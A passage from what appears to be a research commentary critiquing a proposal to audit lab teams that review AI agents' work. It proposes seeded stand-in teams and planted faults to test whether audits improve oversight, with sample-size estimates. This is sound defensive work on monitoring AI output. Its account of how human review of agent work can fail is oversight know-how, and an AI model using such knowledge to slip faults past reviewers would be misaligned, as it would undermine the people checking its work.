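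If teams passed 98% of their audits, that rate would be as hard for outsiders to interpret as any other approval rate. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a pilot with few failures couldn't distinguish well-informed staff from audits that don't work. One of their success criteria is also weak. It requires two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time, but two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree on about 90.5% of them. A better test would measure how far their agreement exceeds chance.

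### A trial of the auditors and the audited

The auditors also need to be tested with seeded cases. In half of the audits, a laboratory could replace the real team with engineers of similar skill who had not worked on the contribution and had spent one day with its documents and an AI summary. To keep the auditors from knowing which group they were questioning, the trial would have to omit the check of attendees against the project's history. If the auditors passed most of the stand-ins, a pass would mean little. If they failed most of the stand-ins and passed most of the real teams, the grades would measure something that people can't acquire in a day.

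A second experiment would test whether audits make review safer. The laboratory would randomly assign some teams to face possible audits for six months and change nothing for the others. The embedded evaluators would plant faults in the work that agents hand to both groups, count how many each group catches before approving the work, and remove the rest before they reach a training run. If audits raised the catch rate from 15% to 30%, the evaluators would need about 120 planted faults in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some teams are much better than others at catching faults.

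The evaluators should also record how much work each group finishes. If the audited teams find more faults but finish less work, the laboratory can calculate how much output it loses for each extra fault caught. If they pass their audits but find no more faults than the other teams, they are learning from the audits to explain their work but not to check it better.
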